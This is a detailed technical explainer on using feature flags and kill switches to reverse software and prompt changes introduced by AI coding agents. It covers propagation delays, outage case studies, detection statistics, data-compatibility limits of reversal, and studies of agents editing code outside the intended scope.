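# Feature flags and kill switches for reversing changes made by AI agents

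## What are feature flags and kill switches, and why do they matter for work done by AI agents?

A feature flag is a named setting that a program reads while it runs to select which behaviour to carry out. The program checks the flag with an ordinary if-statement. Software teams use flags to install new code without showing it to users, to show it to some users before others, and to withdraw it if it causes problems. A kill switch is a flag that a team keeps for turning a behaviour off quickly. Programmers also call flags toggles, switches, flippers or bits. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams, 2019) dates the use of flags for frequent software delivery to the photo site Flickr in 2009.

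Their example of a flag chooses between two search algorithms. With a fallback value added, it looks like this:

```python
def search(query):
    use_new = flags.get("new-search", fallback=False)
    if use_new:
        return new_search(query)    # new path
    else:
        return old_search(query)    # off path
```

A system called a flag service usually stores the state of `new-search` and sends it to running programs, so an engineer can change it from a web page without editing the code. The new path runs when the flag is on, and the off path, usually the older behaviour, runs when it is off. If the program cannot get a state from the flag service, for instance because the network is down, it uses the fallback value, here `False`. A program that starts up during such a failure would therefore run the old search.

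### Deploying, releasing and going back

Deploying code means installing it on production machines, the ones that serve real users. Releasing it means activating the deployed code for those users. Without flags, the two happen together. A flag lets a team deploy new code switched off and release it later by turning the flag on.

GitHub's *How we ship code faster and safer with feature flags* describes how the company's engineers put any potentially risky change behind a flag, deploy it, and then enable the flag for everyone or for a percentage of "actors", which can be users, organisations or code repositories. In a gradual rollout, engineers raise that percentage in steps while watching for faults. An actor who has the flag keeps it as the percentage grows, so the feature does not come and go between visits.

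If the new behaviour turns out badly, the team can roll back the code or turn off the flag. A rollback reinstalls an earlier version, while turning off the flag keeps the installed version and changes only which branch of the if-statement runs. GitHub says that turning off a flag takes seconds, while a rollback takes minutes and holds up everyone else's deployments. A rollback also removes everything else released in the same version, "including the eleven changes that were fine" (Casalboni, 2026, *How can feature flags act as kill switches to prevent AI-generated code*). This matters more when agents submit changes all day, because each version then contains more unrelated work. Casalboni works for Unleash, which sells a flag service, but GitHub reports similar advantages from its own practice.

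A flag controls only the code inside its if-statement. If a new version will not start at all, or the fault is in a library that both paths load, flipping the flag won't help and the team needs a rollback or a fix. The off path also has to work when someone needs it. GitHub runs its automated tests in two builds, one with every flag disabled and one with every flag enabled. This tests most of the old and new code but few of the flag combinations that real users encounter. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations.

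### Kinds of flag

Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues classify flags by purpose, which largely determines how long a flag should be kept. Four of their types matter most here.

| Kind | Purpose | Intended lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | Keep new or unfinished code in the shared codebase, switched off until it is ready | Short |
| Experiment | Compare versions of a feature by their effect on users | Short |
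| Operational | Let operators control how a running system behaves, including disabling a feature that misbehaves | Long |
| Permission | Give particular users particular functions, such as features for paying customers | Long |

All four look the same in the code. An engineer or coding agent can't tell from `if use_new` whether the flag is left over from last month's release or is the only way to shut off a payment system, so teams have to record that somewhere else. Unleash, for example, lets customers mark a flag as a kill switch when they create it, which Casalboni recommends to help anyone scanning a long list of flags in the middle of the night. Flags that outlive their purpose add to what engineers call flag debt, and confusion about what a flag does can be expensive. The trading firm Knight Capital lost nearly $400 million in 2012 after an update reused an old flag.

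### How a kill switch differs from a release flag

A release flag starts off, and the team widens it until everyone has the new behaviour. A kill switch belongs to the operational kind and guards behaviour that starts on. Ideally nobody touches it for years. Casalboni's standard pattern inverts the flag, so that switching it on stops the new code:

```python
def price(cart):
    if flags.get("killswitch.new-pricing", fallback=False):
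        return old_pricing(cart)
    return new_pricing(cart)
```

The inversion changes the effect of the fallback value. In the search example, a program that cannot get a flag state runs the old code. Here the same `False` leaves the new pricing code running, which the switch exists to stop. Setting the fallback to `True` would fix that, but any fault in the flag service would then turn off the new code even when it was working properly. Casalboni advises having programs read flags from a local copy of the settings, so that they seldom need the fallback. While such a program is cut off from the flag service, though, it still cannot receive new instructions.

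Casalboni treats the kill switch and the gradual rollout as complements, since the rollout limits how many people a fault affects and the switch limits for how long. The suggested first step is to expose 5% of traffic to the change and hold it there long enough for real error rates to show. Both need to be set up in advance. The software blogger paddo (2026) observes in *The Rollback Is the Product* that adding a kill switch during an outage requires the very deployment the team was hoping to avoid.

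### Two senses of "behaviour that an agent introduced"

AI agents bring new behaviour into production in two ways, and flags deal with them differently.

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, is an AI system that writes and changes code and may also operate the tools that deploy that code. The code it writes is ordinary software, so a feature flag works the same way whether an agent or a person wrote the function it controls.

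The other sense is what an AI agent does while running inside a product. Vercel (2026), a company that hosts web applications, reports that its support agent, Vertex, automates 91% of its support tickets. Such an agent's behavior depends on its model, its prompt (the written instructions it works under), the tools it can call, and the surrounding code. A flag can control any of these, for example by switching the agent to an earlier prompt or removing its ability to issue refunds.

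According to paddo, most teams don't apply any of their controls for code changes to changes in prompts and models. paddo's example is Anthropic, which in April 2026 traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code's quality to three changes, including a cut in the model's reasoning effort and an instruction to be less verbose. Internal tests had shown no regression, and Anthropic promised to roll out such changes gradually in future. paddo doubts that a gradual rollout is enough on its own, because showing a change to 5% of users for six hours reveals little if the damage surfaces as complaints three weeks later. Teams may therefore take longer to notice that a change to a product agent needs reversing than to reverse it with a flag.

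### Why fast reversal has become more pressing

The argument for putting agents' work behind feature flags is that people now read less of the code before it runs, so they need a quicker way to withdraw it afterwards. Figures from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to several steps of that argument, but most come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

In June 2026 Vercel announced that coding agents triggered more than half of all deployments to its infrastructure, up from fewer than 3% six months before. Vercel's *Agentic Infrastructure*, an earlier page, had put the share at over 30% and credited three-quarters of those deployments to Claude Code. Vercel markets itself as infrastructure for agents, and its customers are not a representative sample of the industry. As paddo points out, the count also includes previews, which are temporary deployments that let someone look at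 a change before it goes live, and agents create them in bulk. The figure is therefore good evidence of who starts changes but not of how much live traffic runs on agents' code. Spotify, a buyer in this market rather than a vendor, has also seen growth in code changes. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how the company changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity in response.

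The usual source on code review is Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Developers normally submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it into the shared code. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) used two years of records from 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest. The number of pull requests merged without review by either a person or an AI rose 31.3%. With that increase, a team that used to merge ten unreviewed changes a month would now merge about thirteen, however many it merges in total. Six months later, Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) used newer data and put the rise at 76.3%.

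Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) looked at a small sample of 230 agent-written pull requests merged in the more substantial public repositories in May and early June 2026, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. People reviewed 87.5% of Cursor's changes and 33.3% of Claude Code's. Some of this is deliberate policy. Arthur Viegers of Cursor told a Vercel conference that Shopify and Amplitude let automated review approve and merge 60 to 70% of low-risk pull requests, while a two-line change to authentication still goes to a person.

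It is harder to establish whether the unread code then causes more trouble. In Faros' spring report, incidents per pull request rose 242.7% between low and high AI use, but in the later data they rose only 14.5%. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the same report's increases of 57.9% in monthly incidents and 16.2% in merged pull requests per developer, which would imply that incidents per pull request rose by roughly a third if the teams stayed the same size. A measure that changes this much in half a year is weak evidence about the risk of a single AI-assisted change. Total monthly incidents rose substantially in both datasets, by 57.9% in the first and 125.4% in the second, and on-call engineers have to deal with all of them. These are all correlations within teams over time, so they include the effects of anything else that changed as AI use grew. They also mostly describe people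 working with AI tools, since agents acting on their own opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in the spring data.

New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) surveyed 200 American technology managers whose organisations use AI to write software. Of these managers, 78% said production incidents had increased over the past year, while 94% rated AI-written code above human code at review. 62% said their teams often ship AI-written code without checking it line by line. New Relic blames the incidents on the AI-written code, but nobody traced them to their causes. New Relic also sells monitoring software, and it describes the gap between review and production as a "strategic opening" for that market.

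Google's *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025) found that respondents who had adopted AI more fully reported more unstable software delivery, along with higher throughput and better code quality. This too is an association among survey answers. The report comes from Google Cloud's DORA programme, which has surveyed software teams for over a decade. Google sells AI coding tools, so the instability finding goes against its commercial interest. The researchers also found no sign that AI adoption reduced the harmful effects of instability on product performance and burnout, which they checked to test the common defence that fast AI-assisted repairs make instability harmless.

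DORA also asked how long it takes to restore service after a change goes wrong. Only 21.3% of respondents said less than an hour, and more than two in five said a day or longer. These recovery times help explain the appeal of a switch that acts in seconds, but the question did not separate teams that use flags from teams that do not, so the answers cannot show how much time flags save.

Because code review has declined, Casalboni recommends that teams working with agents put a kill switch on any code that no person has read in full. Applied literally at the companies in New Relic's survey, this rule would put a switch on much of what they ship. Casalboni warns in the same article that flagging every generated function would leave a team with thousands of flags and no way to reason about them, and suggests reserving switches for code where failure is damaging or hard to detect, such as calls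 to payment processors, new database queries, and anything that writes data. Someone still has to identify which parts of an agent's change fall into these categories, which is difficult when nobody has read the code.

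## How fast does turning off a flag take effect?

On servers with ordinary settings, turning off a flag takes between a fraction of a second and a minute to take effect. On web pages and phones, it can take more than an hour. The fault often affects users for much longer, because someone first has to notice it and work out what to turn off, and the system may then need time to recover.

### The path of a flip

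Suppose an engineer turns off `new-search`, the flag in the first example. The flag service stores the new state. Every program that uses the flag contains an SDK (software development kit), a library from the flag service's maker that fetches flag states and keeps a copy in memory. When the new state arrives, the SDK overwrites its copy. The next time a user searches, the if-statement reads "off" from memory and the program runs the old search. Searches already past the if-statement still finish with the new search.

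LaunchDarkly's *Key Concepts* says that reading a flag takes less than a millisecond because the SDK doesn't need to make a network call. LaunchDarkly sells a flag service, as do most of the companies that publish such figures.

Nearly all the delay comes from delivering the change to the application's SDK. With streaming, the SDK keeps a connection open and the flag service pushes each change through it. LaunchDarkly says this typically takes under 200 milliseconds, and Harness's *Introducing streaming architecture* reports that complete flag changes arrived in under a second in the company's own tests. With polling, the SDK asks for changes at a regular interval. ConfigCat's *Polling Modes & Caching* gives a default of 60 seconds, and the *Feature Flags Reference* that the radio observatory SKAO provides for its programmers lists 15 seconds for Unleash's Python SDK.

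Programs poll at different times. With a 60-second interval, the average program receives the flag change after 30 seconds and the slowest after a minute. Until then, some servers run the old search while others still run the new one.

Unleash argues in *Streaming flags is a paper tiger* that polling is enough for most server software, while Harness chose streaming as its default. Both companies are defending their own products. The difference between 200 milliseconds and 15 seconds hardly matters for a fault that took half an hour to notice.

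Web pages and phones are slower to pick up a change. According to LaunchDarkly's description of its architecture, some mobile apps poll to save their users' data allowance. An app that is closed or offline doesn't receive the change until it reconnects. The slowest defaults here are in *Technical considerations*, documentation from Kameleoon, a company that sells website experiments and flags. Kameleoon's SDKs poll every 60 minutes unless the customer changes the setting or pays for streaming, and a browser treats its saved copy of the flags as valid for 90 minutes.

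Kameleoon gives an example with a shorter interval of 15 minutes. A visitor sees a feature, the team turns it off 10 minutes later, and the visitor returns 20 minutes after that. The page loads from the saved copy, so the visitor sees the feature again while the SDK fetches the new state in the background. The feature disappears only when the visitor next opens a page. This delay is harmless for a misplaced button, but if a checkout page is charging customers twice, each returning customer could be double-charged once more.

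The program's own code can cause longer delays than any of these. A flip has no effect on a program that reads the flag once when it starts:

```python
# Read once: a flip does nothing until the program restarts
USE_NEW = flags.get("new-billing", fallback=False)

# Read for each invoice: a flip takes effect at the next one
for invoice in invoices:
    if flags.get("new-billing", fallback=False):
        bill_new(invoice)
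    else:
        bill_old(invoice)
```

Long-running jobs often read a flag only once, at the start, so turning it off doesn't affect a run already in progress. If a job checks the flag at midnight and then processes two million invoices until morning, turning the flag off at one o'clock changes nothing that night. Checking the flag for every invoice fixes this, but turning it off partway through leaves a batch with two kinds of invoice. Engineers sometimes read a flag only once to avoid such mixtures, and then they need another way to stop the job.

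### Where the time goes

A reversal can be divided into four stages: detecting the fault, deciding what to turn off, propagating the flag change, and recovering. Google published times for all four after two of its outages in 2025. One report is Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025). Ventrata, a Google customer, reposted the other in full as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

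| Stage | 19 May 2025 | 12 June 2025, slowest region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting | 45 minutes | About 2 minutes |
| Deciding, including diagnosis | 6 hours 21 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| Preparing and propagating the reversal | 26 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| Recovering | 1 hour 10 minutes | Up to 2 hours |

The May outage began when a configuration change mistakenly turned off a flag. The flag controlled how Google's systems reported the state of virtual machines, the rented computers on which customers run their software. Machines that should have shut down got stuck, and the backlog slowed the creation of new ones. Google's engineers spent more than six hours working out the nature and scope of the problem before they began to reverse the change. An instant reversal would have shortened the outage from 8 hours 42 minutes to 8 hours 16 minutes.

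Diagnosis may take longer still when the failing service runs an AI model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that engineers took an average of 1.12 time units to mitigate an incident in a generative AI service, compared with 0.65 in other cloud services. The gap held for every kind of remedy and at every level of severity, which suggests that more severe incidents alone don't explain it. The researchers describe generative AI services as in an early stage of development, so the gap may have narrowed since.

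### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

The June outage is a useful test because Google had a kill switch for the faulty code and still needed hours to recover fully.

Every request to Google's cloud services passes through a system called Service Control, which checks whether the customer may make the request and has enough quota left. On 29 May Google added new quota checks to it. Engineers deployed the new version region by region and saw no problem, because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and none existed yet.

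At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields went into Service Control's database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code tried to use the missing values and crashed. Service Control restarted, read the same policy and crashed again, in every region at once.

The new code had what Google calls a "red button", a kill switch for that part of the policy checks, but no feature flag to turn it on gradually. Google's engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. The button was ready at about 25 minutes and fully rolled out within 40. Preparing and distributing it took three-quarters of that time, longer than finding the cause and far longer than the 200 milliseconds that vendors quote for a flip. Congdon (2025), a software engineer who analysed the report, suggests that the team may have expected the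 button to work faster than it did.

Even then, most regions did not recover at once. Google (2025) reported on its Workspace status page that every region except us-central1, in Iowa, had recovered by 12:48, about two hours after the start. In us-central1, the many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database table they all read from. Programs normally avoid this by waiting a random and increasingly long time before each retry, but Service Control did not. Engineers had to limit how fast copies could start and send some of the traffic to other databases, and the region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. Some products that depended on it took longer. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records 2 hours 56 minutes of disruption to its service.

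Customers also had trouble detecting the outage. Google's status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and got no warning from it. An automatic shut-off that depended on the same systems as the product would have failed when they did.

Google says in its report that if a flag had protected the change, "the issue would have been caught in staging", a trial environment used before changes reach customers. Google had deployed the code gradually, but a single worldwide policy change then activated it everywhere at once. Google's engineers use flags to turn on a feature region by region and project by project, starting with internal projects. With a flag, the new checks would have run first where a crash would not have hurt customers.

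In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Hochstein (2025) asks how Google can know that a flag would have exposed the fault in staging. The code crashed only when it processed a policy with blank fields, so turning on the flag in staging would have exposed the fault only if someone had tried such a policy there. If engineers had tested with well-formed policies and finished the gradual rollout before 12 June, the bad data would still have crashed every region. If the rollout had still been under way that day, a flag would certainly have helped, because only the regions and projects with the flag on would have crashed. Google's claim is plausible but stronger than the published facts support.

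Google has since promised to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default. Congdon, whose knowledge of Google's practices is admittedly out of date, thinks this was probably already the rule and that one team failed to follow it. Congdon concludes that kill switches are necessary but not sufficient, and considers Google's promise to roll out data changes around the world in stages more important.

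Fast delivery carries the same risk for flags. At Meta, a configuration change can reach more than a million servers in seconds, and a bad change travels equally fast, according to @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an account by a Meta engineer. Even an emergency switch can do damage this way, as one did at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025. To reduce the risk, Meta tries changes on a few machines before releasing them to the rest. A team may want to skip such checks in an emergency. Customers of AppConfig, the flag service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, can return to the previous settings without waiting for alarms that might block a new change, according to AWS's *Monitoring deployments for automatic rollback*.

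### Automatic shut-off

Software can decide when to pause a rollout or turn off a flag. An engineer chooses a metric, such as errors or response time, sets a limit, and specifies what happens when the metric crosses it. Unleash's *Release management overview* gives the example of pausing a rollout after more than 10 errors in 15 minutes. A team can also have the software turn the flag off entirely, and running programs then get the change at their next poll. The software applies only criteria set in advance, unlike an AI agent that flips flags during an incident.

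AWS (2026) announced in February that AppConfig could reverse a flag change when the monitoring service New Relic raised an alert. AWS says this cuts the time between detection and remedy from minutes to seconds, but that doesn't include the time before the alert, which depends on how often the software checks for problems. LaunchDarkly checks several times a minute, according to its *Regression detection* guide. Optimizely's *Guardrail alerts* describes checks every six hours during the first two weeks of an experiment and less often after that, with automatic pausing off unless the customer asks for it.

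Automatic reversal may also stop being available soon after a rollout ends. In an AWS example, AppConfig monitors for alarms for five minutes after the change reaches everyone, and after that it no longer reverses the change automatically. AWS tells customers to choose a period long enough for their application to produce errors and trigger the alarm.

How long detection takes also depends on traffic. Suppose the old code fails on 1% of requests and the new code on 2%. A team compares two equal groups of requests, one for each version. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the failure rate really has doubled. The standard approximation for the number of requests in each group is:

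```text
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] / (0.02 − 0.01)²
  = 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001
  ≈ 2,300
```

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If the product receives 10,000 requests an hour, the wait depends on what share of them the new code handles:

| Share on new code | Requests an hour on new code | Time to reach 2,300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
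| 1% | 100 | 23 hours |
| 5% | 500 | 4.6 hours |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2.3 hours |
| 50% | 5,000 | 28 minutes |

Smaller faults take much longer to find, because the number of requests needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the two rates. If the new code failed on 1.5% of requests, the team would need about 7,700 requests in each group, which would take more than three days at 1% exposure. If it failed on half of all requests, about a dozen would be enough, and collecting them would take under ten minutes even at 1%.

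Exposing fewer users to the new code limits harm but delays detection, and for a mild fault the two effects roughly cancel. The team needs 2,300 requests on the new code to detect the fault at any exposure, and by then about 23 more requests have failed than would have failed on the old code. Low exposure helps mainly with severe faults and in the time after detection. If the team needs half an hour to react, the faulty code handles another 50 requests at 1% exposure and 5,000 at full exposure. Raising exposure in steps lets the team catch severe faults at the first step and subtler ones later, when there is enough traffic to reveal them.

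A simple error limit also has to suit the amount of traffic. At 10% exposure in this example, the new code handles 250 requests in 15 minutes. With a 2% failure rate, it would produce about five errors, so Unleash's example limit of ten would usually miss the fault. If the same limit covered the whole product, the old code alone would constantly exceed it, producing about 25 errors every 15 minutes.

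The calculation assumes that the team checks the results once, at the end. Software that checks every minute has many more chances to raise a false alarm. With the ordinary test, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. Sequential tests require stronger evidence at each check, which keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level however often the software checks. Such a test may, by chance, need more than 2,300 requests, but it can stop early when a fault is severe.

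Netflix uses this method to compare the whole spread of a metric instead of only its average, so it can notice a version that is slower for a minority of users (*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, 2022). Uber's *Autonomous rollouts regression analysis* adds a rule that treats a rollout as safe if the test has found no regression by the time it reaches the planned number of users. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a method that also automates the increases in exposure, so that healthy features reach everyone sooner.

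False alarms become a bigger problem as a company adds more checks. The Meta engineer gives a hypothetical case where a harmless change has an 86% chance of passing three automatic tests. Adding three more tests, one of them very unreliable, lowers the chance to 23%, and dropping the unreliable one raises it to 76%. Meta now measures each test's reliability by running it on a setting that no program uses, and skips the least reliable tests. The engineer knows of one large problem since then that a skipped test might have caught.

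Low traffic can trigger a reversal. LaunchDarkly's *Guarded rollouts* says that a rollout automatically returns to the old version when too few users reach one of its steps, and AppConfig also rolls back when an alarm has too little data. This is cautious, but a rarely used feature may be rolled back even if nothing is wrong with it. LaunchDarkly offers the same monitoring for AI agents' settings, but the team first has to find a metric that falls when the agent's answers get worse.

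### Do flags shorten failures or reduce defects?

The closest thing to a direct test is weak. In *How the adoption of feature toggles correlates with branch merges and defects*, Prutchi, Campos Junior and Murta (2020) found 949 open-source projects on GitHub that used a ready-made flag library. For the questions about defects, they kept the 79 with enough history before and after adopting the library. They compared these with 97 popular projects that used no such library, splitting each of those projects' histories at its midpoint.

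The average total time spent fixing defects rose after projects adopted flags, but the researchers could not confirm that flags were the reason, or that flags affected the number of defects. Projects that had used flags from their first day had about five times the rate of reported defects of those that adopted them later, but this comparison can mislead because the projects in the first group were mostly tiny, with two developers on average.

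The measurements are also a poor guide to how fast turning off a flag takes effect. Prutchi and colleagues counted an issue as a defect if its labels or text contained words such as "error", "problem" or "wrong", and measured how long it stayed open. A kill switch can end the harm to users in a minute, but this measure would miss that benefit if the issue stayed open for weeks until a developer repaired the code. The data also stop in May 2018, before coding agents existed, and many open-source projects don't run a live service that anyone could switch back.

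The case that flags shorten failures therefore rests on how they work and on companies' accounts of their own practice, such as GitHub's comparison of seconds with minutes. A better study would compare how long users were affected by incidents at one company when the faulty code had a flag and when it did not. That comparison could still mislead, because engineers tend to put flags on the changes they expect to go wrong.

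## Which agent-made changes can a flag reverse, and which can it not?

Turning off a flag restores the earlier behaviour only if four conditions hold:

- The flag covers the whole change.
- The program checks the flag before the fault can occur.
- The off path still exists and works.
- The off path can read whatever data the new path wrote.

Turning off a flag changes only what the program does next. It does not undo payments the code behind the flag has already made, emails it has sent or records it has written.

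### Covering the whole change

In *Vibe Coding Best Practices*, ConfigCat's Valentinyi-Harmath tells developers to put every AI-written feature behind a flag so that they can withdraw it without a hotfix or emergency deployment. One of the article's examples would be harder to withdraw. A developer asks for a new data-processing step, and the AI builds it on an existing function that the billing module also uses. If the AI edits that function to suit the new step, billing changes too, and turning off the flag doesn't undo that change.

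In *When Feature Flags Do And Don't Make Sense*, the software blogger RP (2019) points out that a developer who wraps a change in a flag may still introduce a bug that switching the flag can't fix. RP prefers to roll back first and investigate later, at least in teams that control their own deployments. With a rollback, nobody has to work out which flag covers the fault.

Putting a whole change behind a flag is harder when an agent does several tasks at once. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40% of agent-written pull requests combined multiple tasks. If one pull request rewrites refunds, changes the logging and updates a date library, turning off a flag around the refund code leaves the other two changes live. A flag can also miss part of a single feature. GitLab tells its developers to put a flag on the server code as well as on the button that calls it, because hiding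 the button doesn't stop people from reaching the feature.

### An early check and a working off path

Code that runs at startup may crash before the program checks any flags. GitLab warns its developers not to use flags at this stage, partly because the database that stores flag states may not exist yet on a new installation.

GitLab requires both the on and off paths to work for as long as the flag remains in the code. The off path can break even if nobody edits it, because the code around it keeps changing. RP quotes a programmer whose former employer had two major outages in two years after the flag system failed and defunct flags defaulted to off.

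### Data that the off path cannot read

Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a new version that compresses data before saving it. Once it has saved anything, rolling back causes errors because the old code reads the data without decompressing it. Turning off a flag causes the same errors if the decompression code is inside the same if-statement as the compression code.

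Amazon's engineers split such a change in two. Suppose a service stores its records as XML and the team wants to move to JSON, another text format. The engineers first deploy code that reads both formats but still writes XML. They check that every server has it and usually wait a few days, in case they need to return to an older version. Only then do they start writing JSON. A flag can control that last step:

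```python
def load(record):                  # no flag: reads both formats
    if record.format == "json":
        return parse_json(record)
    return parse_xml(record)

def save(record):
    if flags.get("write-json", fallback=False):
        write_json(record)
    else:
        write_xml(record)
```

If the team turns off `write-json`, the program goes back to writing XML and can still read the JSON records it has already saved. The team has to keep the XML reader until it has converted every old record.

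Servers receive a flag change at different times, so old and new behaviour also have to work side by side. Amazon describes servers that signal to each other every five seconds and close the connection if a signal is late. A coding agent could change the interval to ten seconds by editing one number. Putting that number behind a flag wouldn't make the change safe, because whenever the flag was turned on or off, servers still expecting a signal every five seconds would close connections to those sending one every ten. The engineers would first have to make every server tolerate ten-second gaps.

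The data problem arose in Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, with a flag for a new encryption method. Kubernetes' *KEP-3299* warns that turning off the flag without first converting the stored data "will result in data loss". The data remain on disk, but the program can't decrypt them unless someone turns the flag back on and the key still exists. Kubernetes locked the flag on in the finished version of the feature.

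The off path may also reject things that users made while the flag was on. KubeVirt runs virtual machines on Kubernetes. In *Disabling Feature Gates with running VMs*, KubeVirt developer Cano Cano (2024) described how, after the team turned off a feature's flag, a validation check refused a request to stop a machine that used the feature.

Turning off a flag avoids the problems that database migrations and data format changes cause for an ordinary rollback only if the code that runs when the flag is off can still use the database as the new code left it. Spotify says on the website of its flag service, Confidence, that turning off a flag "bypasses" these problems, but that is true only under this condition.

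### Changes that usually escape a flag

Some changes can't practically be put behind a flag. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, requires a flag for every feature launch where one is feasible, and even for a one-line change that could affect stability. It makes exceptions for updates to third-party libraries and for core data structures where keeping both versions would be nearly impossible. One such change compressed the memory addresses in Chrome's JavaScript engine, where checking a flag at every use of an address would have been impractical.

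| Change | Why turning off a flag is not enough | What it needs instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency upgrade | Both paths usually load the same version of the library | Deploy the upgrade by itself, so that a rollback removes nothing else |
| Startup code | It can crash before the program checks a flag | Start the new version on a few machines first, and roll back if it fails |
| Build setting | It takes effect before the program runs | Reinstall the earlier build, or rebuild with the old setting |
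| Dropped database column | The off path may still read the column | Keep the column until nobody needs the off path |
| Wider permissions | Someone may already have used the extra access | Revoke the access and check the logs for what people did with it |
| Payment | The money has left | Make a correcting payment or charge, with code written beforehand |
| Email | The recipient has it | Send a correction |
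| Cached web page | Copies remain on other machines | Clear the caches |

Renaming a column is a common way to drop one by accident. Suppose an agent renames `amount` to `refund_total` and puts the code that uses the new name behind a flag. The database has only one set of columns, so the off path, which still uses `amount`, fails as soon as the rename takes effect. freeCodeCamp's *How to manage blue green deployments on AWS ECS with database migrations* recommends expand-contract, in which the team adds the new column, moves the code to it, and removes the old column last. As long as the team may still want to turn off the flag, the new path has to write to both columns. Otherwise the off path will read an empty `amount` in every row that the new path created.

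A flag can reverse a permission change more completely when the change restricts access than when it grants access. GitLab requires flags on changes that restrict what users may do, and turning off such a flag restores their access. If a change grants too much access, turning off its flag can't retrieve a file that someone has already copied.

Many permissions also sit in a database or a cloud account, where the program's flags have no effect. paddo traces Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions. The change made a query return duplicate rows, which produced a file too large for Cloudflare's software and crashed it. Cloudflare's list of fixes included more kill switches, which can't undo a change to database permissions but can stop a program from using the resulting bad data.

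Flags are more useful than rollbacks for mobile apps because a company can't reinstall last week's version on its customers' phones. For this reason, paddo considers risky mobile changes the best argument for flags.

### A refund calculation behind a flag

Suppose a coding agent rewrites a shop's refund calculation behind a flag, and the shop turns the flag on for 10% of refunds. The new code adds sales tax twice, so every refund it calculates is too large. After 30 minutes someone notices and turns off the flag. At 1,200 refunds an hour, the number that took the new path is:

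```text
1,200 refunds an hour × 0.5 hours × 10% = 60 refunds
```

Turning off the flag protects later refunds, but the shop still has to correct 60 payments and 60 records. If its servers poll for flag changes once a minute, it should expect about one more incorrect refund, because the average server waits 30 seconds for the change and the new path handles two refunds a minute.

The shop first has to find the 60 overpaid refunds, and its logs may not be enough. GitLab's servers record flag states for only 20% of requests, and at that rate the shop's logs would identify about 12 of the refunds. Storing the version of the calculation with each refund is more reliable. Engineers can then rerun the old calculation to work out how much the shop overpaid each customer. The shop's managers can decide whether to ask for the money back, and they may prefer to take the loss on small amounts.

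The records can cause a second fault after the flag is off. Suppose the agent's code stores amounts in cents, so a $24 refund appears as 2400, while the old code uses dollars. When one of these customers returns another item from the same order, the old code reads the earlier refund as $2,400 and rejects the new request. The team has to convert the 60 records or change the old code to handle the new format.

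For a calculation, a team can avoid most of this by running both versions at first, paying the amount from the old one and logging any difference. The log would have shown the double tax at the first refund, without anyone receiving a wrong payment. This works only if the new function only calculates. If it also sends the money, the team has to separate the calculation from the payment first.

GitLab's estimate of a flag's value includes clean-up after an outage. In its illustrative units, a feature costs 10 to build and a flag adds 1. An outage costs a further 10 without a flag, or 2 with one. If *p* is the chance of an outage, a flag lowers the average total cost when 1 + 2*p* is less than 10*p*, which means a chance above one in eight. GitLab, however, argues for planning around the worst case instead of the average. For refunds, 2 is probably too low, because correcting a payment takes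 the same work whether or not the code had a flag. Here the saving comes from the gradual rollout, since at full exposure the shop would have had 600 refunds to correct.

### How coding agents get the wrapping wrong

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often agents put their changes behind flags, or how often those flags work. Researchers could look for the answer in *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of 932,791 agent-written pull requests. Recent work on flags covers other topics. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (2026) covers how many flags Kubernetes and GitLab have and how long those flags last, while *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers flag removal at DoorDash. The available evidence comes from more general studies of how agents treat existing code.

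One likely mistake is to edit shared code outside the flag:

```python
def round_money(x):                # the agent edits this function
    ...

def refund(order):
    if flags.get("new-refunds", fallback=False):
        return new_refund(order)   # calls round_money
    return old_refund(order)       # calls round_money too
```

The edit to `round_money` changes the refunds on both paths of the if-statement. A reviewer who reads only `refund` will miss this because the if-statement itself looks correct.

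*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents asked to fill in a missing function in a real project also changed code they should have left alone. Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.5 model did so in 0.17% of tasks, while smolagents, an open-source agent running a weaker model, did so in 21.5%. Newer models have since replaced these. The tasks were small, and an agent rewriting a whole calculation has more reason to touch shared code.

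Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested more recent models on longer work. They gave ten agents sequences of 20 requests, each building on the code left from the previous request. Depending on the model, the agent broke at least one test that had previously passed in 23% to 43% of attempts at a sequence. If every request carried the same independent risk, that would be roughly 1% to 3% per request. Developers might stop looking for damage this infrequent, even though it would matter to a team that merges hundreds of agent-written changes a month.

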